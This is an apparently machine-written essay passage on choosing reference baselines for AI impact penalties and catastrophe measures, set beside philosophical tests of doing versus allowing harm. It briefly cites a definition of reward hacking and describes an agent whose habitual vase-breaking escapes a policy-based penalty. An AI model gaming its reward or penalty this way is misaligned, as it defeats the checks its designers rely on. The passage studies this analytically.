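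One advantage of an average over any single ∅ is that it can avoid favouring inaction. Lindner and colleagues point out that in chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow quickly, every action leads to a very different future from the no-op. The penalty then discourages acting at all, unless λ is too small for the penalty to prevent harm. Suppose three actions each make a different one of three auxiliary goals attainable, so that their Q values are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the first action is ∅, the penalties are 0, 2 and 2. If the reference is the average, each penalty is 4/3, so the penalty no longer favours inaction, but it also doesn't help the agent choose between the actions.

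### What a policy-weighted average depends on

COMA averages Q values weighted by the policy's action probabilities, which can avoid the problem of duplicate actions. If a policy goes left a third of the time, it can split that third between two "left" buttons in any proportion without changing the average. If it stays and goes right a third of the time each, the penalties are again 1.539, 0.054 and 1.539.

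This works only if duplicating an action leaves the probability of each effect unchanged. If "left" is listed twice, an untrained neural network that gives each entry in the list the same probability would go left half the time, and the penalties would be those of the uniform average over that list. Random exploration causes the same problem if it chooses among entries rather than among distinct effects.

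The penalty also depends on the agent's policy. If the agent goes right with probability 0.8 and chooses each of the other actions with probability 0.1, its average Q values are 6.788 and 7.865. These are close to the Q values of "right", so moving right incurs a penalty of only 0.462, while staying incurs 1.077. The penalty for moving right shrinks further as the agent does so more often, and reaches zero when the agent always goes right.

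A reference that follows the agent's behaviour is useful for dividing credit. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) shows that in a deterministic environment, the return from a single run equals the policy's average return plus the variations caused by the actions in that run. Following the agent's behaviour is a serious defect when the aim is to prevent damage, because regular damage becomes part of the average. An agent that had learned to break every vase in its path would receive no penalty for breaking the next one.

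The designer could prevent this by taking the average over a policy that the agent can't change, such as one based on a record of how people behave in the same environment. Duplicate buttons would then make no difference, as long as the policy gave each effect the same total probability however many buttons produced it. But the designer would have to choose that policy, as in Turner's proposal for the car on the highway.

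### Reference values for a whole run

Other researchers need a reference for judging an agent's overall performance rather than for penalizing single actions. They could use the best or the worst value that an agent could achieve. The dynamics and the reward function determine both values without any ∅, and renaming or duplicating actions changes neither. Marklund and colleagues reject both for defining a catastrophe. An agent can fall short of the best value and still do good. The worst value describes an agent that deliberately pursues the opposite of what people want, but they are concerned with agents that cause harm as a by-product of some other goal.

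Random behaviour is another common reference. In a 2015 paper on DQN, Mnih and colleagues scaled scores so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and a human gets 1. Marklund and colleagues expect a random agent to do little harm in Minecraft, but note that random actions could be disastrous elsewhere. The reference also depends on the action list, since listing an action twice makes a random agent take it more often.

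Their own definition uses two values. The baseline value V^∅ is the discounted reward that people can expect if nobody deploys the agent, calculated from the separate transition matrix P_∅. The orthogonal value V^⊥ is what they can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences, such as a Minecraft world filled with random blocks. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

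V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅.

At η = 0 this includes any performance no better than having no agent, and at η = 1 it includes only performance no better than the orthogonal value.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a board of 48 × 48 squares that wraps around at the edges. The reward is high near one randomly placed square and low near another. Earlier human work has brought the state close to the good square. If nobody deploys an agent, people keep moving the state closer, by one square with probability 0.8 at each step, until it gets there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Of the baseline value, 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later human improvements.

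The agent in this gridworld has a "stay" action. By these figures, an agent that always chose it would leave the state where it started and achieve 4.1, which is 3.7 less than the 7.8 achieved with no agent. Since 3.7 / 7.8 is about 0.47, always staying is η-catastrophic for every η up to about 0.47. "Stay" passes the unchanged-state test, but it differs from the agent's absence because a deployed agent here replaces the people who would have moved the state. In the Minecraft example, a human keeps building alongside the AI, so an idle AI would presumably do much less damage.

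This baseline does not depend on an action's name, but somebody has to specify P_∅, which includes a prediction of what people would do without the agent. The orthogonal value also depends on the choice of programming language, because it comes from the unrelated course of events with the shortest description in that language. Marklund and colleagues expect all common languages to give similar results in Minecraft, but they acknowledge that one could construct a language in which the best possible world has the shortest description.

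A designer can also use a whole policy as the reference. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2024 definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which an agent counts as hacking if it beats a reference policy on the stated reward but does worse on the reward people actually want. The definition leaves the choice of reference policy open. An agent that does worse than an excellent policy may still do good, so the comparison alone doesn't establish harm.

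In Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 proposal, which Marklund and colleagues describe as closely related to theirs, the agent can delegate the decision to a human at every step, and the reference is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. On the highway, this would compare the agent with a human driver rather than with a car that no one is driving. On the 48 × 48 board, always delegating would be worth 7.8 if the human made the same improvements as they would without the agent, compared with 4.1 for always choosing "stay".

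Delegating is still an action in the agent's list, but a designer can identify it by its effect of passing control to a person. Its outcome can differ from what would have happened without the agent. If the agent delegates to a passenger who can't drive, the car may crash, although without the agent a competent driver would have been at the wheel. The reference therefore depends on who receives control and how well that person can act at that moment.

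## The person who keeps still: philosophical tests of inaction

Philosophers who study inaction usually start from people, who have no action list and no entry marked ∅. They mainly ask whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it. To answer this, many first try to establish how doing differs from allowing, and some of their tests also apply to agents in games.

### Most of the ways one could have moved

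Jonathan Bennett gave the fullest version of one such test in *The Act Itself* (1995). It rests on two stories, which also appear in "Negation and Abstention". In the first, a vehicle stands on a slope above a cliff, and somebody pushes it over the edge. In the second, the vehicle is already rolling, and somebody who could put a rock in its path doesn't. Most people would say that the first person wrecked the vehicle and the second merely let it crash.

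Bennett explains the difference by counting the ways the person could have moved at that moment, including not moving at all. In the first story, very few of these movements would have sent the vehicle over the cliff. In the second, nearly all would have, because very few would have put the rock in the right place. Conduct is positively relevant to an outcome if most of the possible movements would not have led to it, and negatively relevant if most would. Roughly, positive relevance is making something happen and negative relevance is allowing it.

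Rewording a description doesn't change the count of movements that would make it true. Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, invents the verb "pormit", which means not putting something in another thing's path. "John pormits the vehicle with the rock" contains no "not", but it is made true by the same movements as "John does not put the rock in the vehicle's path".

The count also classifies the relation between someone's conduct and one particular outcome, not an action by itself, so the same NOOP could be positively relevant to one event and negatively relevant to another. We can use it to judge whether an agent let a submarine run out of oxygen, but not to select a single ∅ for a whole game.

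### Dust in a sealed room

In Bennett's best-known example, Henry is in a sealed room with fine metallic dust in the air. If he keeps completely still for two minutes, some of the dust will settle and close a tiny electric circuit, causing some notable event. Any movement will prevent it. Since nearly all of his possible movements prevent the event, he makes it happen by keeping still, whereas if he moves, he merely allows it not to happen.

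Many philosophers find this hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two versions by Warren Quinn, in which the event is an explosion that kills a man called Bill.

| Case | Henry's conduct | By Bennett's count | By common intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust closes the circuit unless Henry moves | keeps still | he makes Bill die | he lets Bill die |
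| A motion detector triggers the explosion if Henry moves | waves an arm | he lets Bill die | he kills Bill |

Quinn adds that Henry may keep still in the first case if he must do so to save five other people, but may not set off the detector to save five. If our moral judgments follow the distinction between doing and allowing, the count gives the wrong result in both cases.

Bennett thinks people generalize from ordinary life, where most other movements would usually have had the same result as keeping still. He also asks us to imagine Henry sweating and straining to stay still because he wants the event to happen, which feels much more like making it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a stronger example of his, in which someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest and she will suffocate unless he moves. If he stays where he is, he seems to kill her. This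 at least shows that keeping still isn't always merely allowing something to happen.

Quinn's account depends on whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or an inaction. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* reports Bennett's objection that this leaves "inaction" unexplained. If failing to push a boulder is an inaction, Quinn needs to explain why pushing it isn't the inaction of failing to leave it alone.

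Quinn also allows that a person can kill by inaction. Suppose you are on a train and could stop it before it hits someone on the track, but you let it run because you want to reach your destination. Quinn says you kill that person, because the train is acting on your behalf. In the Flatland railway simulation, the "Do Nothing" action keeps a moving train moving. By Quinn's account, a dispatcher who chose it so that the train would reach its destination would be doing harm if the train hit someone.

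### Measuring the space of movements

Bennett's test depends on what "most of the ways one could have moved" means. There seem to be infinitely many ways both to push a vehicle and not to push it, so Bennett compares how specific two descriptions are instead of counting movements. Each movement that puts the rock in place has an "echo", a similar movement that just misses. The echoes are as specific as the originals but make up only a small part of all the movements that fail to stop the vehicle.

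Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, objects that we can check whether an echo is exactly as specific as its original only if both describe a single precise movement. If they do, there are infinitely many pairs, and pairing no longer establishes that two sets are the same size. For example, we can pair every number between 0 and 1 with a number on the whole line and have none left over in either set. In *The Act Itself*, Bennett suggested that the number of movements is finite, because a brain has finitely many neurons with finitely many relevant states. Woollard replies that a push takes time, and that even finitely many states can follow one another in infinitely many ways unless time comes in indivisible steps.

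Woollard measures sets of movements differently. She describes a movement by how far each muscle has lengthened or shortened at every instant. To get the distance between two movements, she squares their differences and adds them up over all muscles and the whole period. A ball of radius r contains every movement closer than r to its centre. One set of movements is larger than another if covering it takes more balls of radius r, for every sufficiently small r. This measure confirms that most movements would not have put the rock in the vehicle's path.

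A sound measure can still give odd results. Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, imagines a person who can move in any direction at speeds up to M. The possible velocities form a disc of radius M, and speeds above M/2 take up three-quarters of the disc. Moving fast therefore counts as negative, and moving slowly or not at all counts as positive, which Pruss thinks is quite wrong.

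Bennett could answer that three to one is not enough, because he requires an extremely uneven split and accepts that otherwise there may be no answer. But velocities above a tenth of M cover 99% of the disc, so the oddity returns at a lower speed. These proportions also depend on measuring the possibilities by area. If we instead gave equal weight to equal ranges of speed, only half the possibilities would be faster than M/2. The same choice between area and radius determined how often a random agent left the Atari joystick centred.

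### A submarine with 18 inputs or seven

Short action lists seem to avoid these difficulties, because we can count the entries. Woollard's measure also counts the entries in a list of distinct inputs, since a small enough ball around one input contains no other.

Counting movements also causes a problem, though. Woollard mentions an almost paralysed man who can only leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it further down. Either press calls a nurse. Two of his three possible movements have this result, so calling the nurse seems to qualify as an omission. She suggests we can avoid this by looking more carefully at which movements count as possible.

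Most game-playing agents are in a similar position. Suppose a submarine in Seaquest is deep underwater and low on oxygen, with a diver on board and nothing in its way. It surfaces in time if the agent holds any of the six joystick inputs that include "up", and runs out of oxygen if the agent holds any of the other 12. If we classify by simple majority, an agent that holds NOOP lets the submarine run out of oxygen, because most of the 18 inputs have the same result.

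If a programmer cuts the list to NOOP and the six inputs that include "up", only one of the seven leads to suffocation, so an agent that holds NOOP now makes the submarine suffocate. The game's rules, the input and the submarine's fate are unchanged.

A split of twelve to six is not extreme, so Bennett might decline to give a verdict. The splits become extreme if we count sequences of inputs instead. In a simplified version of the game, the surface is 12 steps above the submarine, the oxygen lasts for 20 choices, and each "up" or "down" moves the submarine one step. Only 0.08% of the possible sequences bring the submarine to the surface in time with all 18 inputs, compared with 99.9% with the seven.

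Bennett could also reply that the agent has lost some of its abilities. He accepts that the result depends on what a person can do, and the shorter list does remove "down". But a programmer can reverse the majority without removing anything, by listing each of the six "up" inputs ten times, so that 60 of the 72 entries save the submarine. To prevent this, we have to merge duplicate actions, as we did when we averaged over them.

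### What happens when nobody acts

In Bennett's reconstruction of Alan Donagan's test, from *The Theory of Morality* (1977), we ask what would have happened if the person had not exercised any agency, as if asleep or on autopilot. The person allowed the outcome if it would have happened anyway, and made it happen if not. This test does not depend on the number of alternatives.

This is close to the switched-off test. If a switched-off agent has the same effect on the submarine as NOOP, an agent that sends NOOP lets the submarine run out of oxygen whether its action list has 18 entries or seven.

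Donagan's test does not treat stillness as special either. Henry allows the event if he sits relaxed while the dust settles, but he makes it happen if he has an itch that would make him move and resists it with great effort. The robot arm with a weight and no brake is like Henry resisting the itch, because it must exert force to keep still.

Bennett warns against replacing an inactive person with an absent one. The fool who set the vehicle rolling might have done so only because he saw somebody standing nearby. That person's absence would have prevented the danger, but their inaction would not have. An idle agent can differ from an undeployed one in the same way.

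Both tests can fail when there is a backup. In a case by Frances Howard-Snyder, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Victor would still have died if Sassan had done almost anything else, or nothing, so both tests imply that Sassan merely let him die. Impact penalties have the same problem when two AI systems are each ready to take over the other's task.

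According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard repairs the test by counting the movements that would have left the relevant fact about Sassan's conduct true. That fact is that he shot Victor, and very few of his possible movements involve shooting him. The count then gives the right answer, but someone first has to pick out the relevant fact.

### Default and deviant behaviour

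Researchers who study causation have a related problem. Suppose a forest burns if lightning strikes or somebody drops a match, and both happen. We would normally call each a cause. Now suppose a man survives his coffee if an assassin decides not to poison it or a bodyguard adds an antidote, and both happen. The logical form is the same, but we would not say that the antidote saved the man, because nobody had poisoned him.

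*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) deals with such problems by adding a theory of defaults to a definition of causation Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. The earlier definition let us test the antidote by imagining that the coffee was poisoned. The new one allows only imagined situations that are at least as normal as the actual one, which rules out the poison. As with the two offices and their mail, the equations alone don't contain the information we need.

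In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) likewise distinguishes a variable's default value from its deviant values. He suggests that we tend to regard a lack of voluntary movement as the default for human behaviour. This view is closer to the common intuition about Henry than to Bennett's count. There are at least three answers to the question of what makes something a default.

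One test of inaction uses the system's own laws. In *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* (2004), Tim Maudlin describes laws that say how something behaves when nothing disturbs it, such as Newton's first law, and laws that say what disturbs it and how. In Lunar Lander, this test selects "do nothing" because that action leaves off the engines, which would disturb the lander's motion. We could also count gravity as a disturbance, but "do nothing" would still be the action that adds none.

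The laws are less helpful in the corridor with a current, because the transition function doesn't determine which part of the movement is undisturbed.

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) allow normality to depend on what usually happens or on what ought to happen. For the car on the highway, we could take the default from statistics about drivers. Suppose they hold the wheel straight 90% of the time overall but turn it left 95% of the time in a left-hand bend. The overall default would take the car off the road in that bend, whereas the default for left-hand bends would keep it in its lane. Both figures are facts about drivers, but someone has to choose which situations to group together.

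Norms can change the default even when the dynamics and the statistics stay the same. Bennett observes that whether we say someone killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was that person's job. Suppose a robot stands beside the conveyor belt while a vase travels towards the end. If the robot's job is to guard the vase, lifting it off the belt is the default, and if the vase breaks, it breaks because the robot failed to act. If the robot's job is to sweep the floor, leaving the vase alone is the default, even though each action has the same effects as before.

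### Why compare with inaction at all?

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can object that no option deserves special status as the point of comparison. The agent should choose the option with the best outcome, whether or not it is called inaction. Bennett draws a similar conclusion from his own test. He argues that if someone's conduct has a disastrous result, it is no excuse that most of the alternatives would have had that result too.

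A point of comparison can also distort our judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of participants chose the certain option. Only 22% of another group chose the same option when it was described as 400 people dying. The outcomes were identical, but the first group read them as lives saved compared with everyone dying, and the second as deaths compared with everyone living.

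The best reply begins with Quinn, who argues that people have a special claim over their own bodies. If others may injure you whenever they stand to gain more than you lose, he reasons, your body belongs to the community rather than to you. Howard-Snyder objects that special protection for the upper half of your body would also give you some say over it, so the argument doesn't explain why protection against interference matters most. Woollard answers that something can belong to you only if other people may not impose their needs or behaviour on it. To identify an imposition, we must distinguish what an agent does to you from what would have happened without its intervention.

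Frances Kamm gives an example that doesn't depend on how we describe the losses. A driver is taking five people to hospital for protection against venomous snakes that will soon reach the town, and one healthy person is blocking the road. It seems wrong to run that person over, even though all six stand to lose their lives.

This reply gives non-intervention a special status, but not stillness or whichever action a designer has marked with ∅. It also risks making agents too passive. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything we do will have unforeseeable harmful effects in the distant future, so if doing harm is especially hard to justify, we should do as little as possible. Impact penalties discourage action in chaotic environments for a similar reason. Charlotte Unruh responds that doing harm is especially hard to justify only when the conduct, judged beforehand,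 raises somebody's risk of harm.

Woollard's more practical reply, in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, is that people can't consider every harmful consequence of their behaviour, so they have a duty to respond to those that are easy to notice. A designer who accepts consequentialism may still want a baseline because the reward function could be wrong, as Turner and colleagues pointed out. This is a reason to have some baseline, but it doesn't settle which one.

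### When a no-op is a convention

David Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969) is the first here to require more than one person to agree on a no-op. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity, such as driving on the left, that solves a coordination problem. The members of a group follow it, expect one another to follow it, and prefer to do so as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative, such as driving on the right, that they would have followed for the same reason if the others had. All of this must be common knowledge in the group.

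A lone designer who marks "left" as ∅ in the five-cell corridor is therefore making a stipulation. It is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because nobody else's choice gives the designer a reason to make it.

Numbering the Atari no-op 0 comes much closer to being a convention. Some learning libraries stop with an error if action 0 isn't called NOOP, so people who build compatible environments have a reason to put it first, and people who write new libraries can expect to find it there. If everyone had put it last, they would have had the same reasons to keep it there. But this convention covers only the action's number.

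The choice of action is a convention only if researchers need to match one another's choice. Suppose several laboratories measure the impact of train dispatchers in Flatland and want comparable results. If some used "Do Nothing" as ∅ and others used "Stop", their penalties would measure different things. If they all use "Do Nothing" because they expect the others to, and would all have used "Stop" had they expected that instead, their no-op is conventional in the strict sense.

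"Stay" in the corridor without a current would not become a convention merely because every researcher used it. If each of them would use "stay" as the baseline for measuring side effects whatever the others did, they are not solving a coordination problem. If they cared more about comparable results, each might switch to "left" once the others had. In that case "stay" would be a convention while they used it, even though it would still be the only action that leaves the agent in place in every cell.
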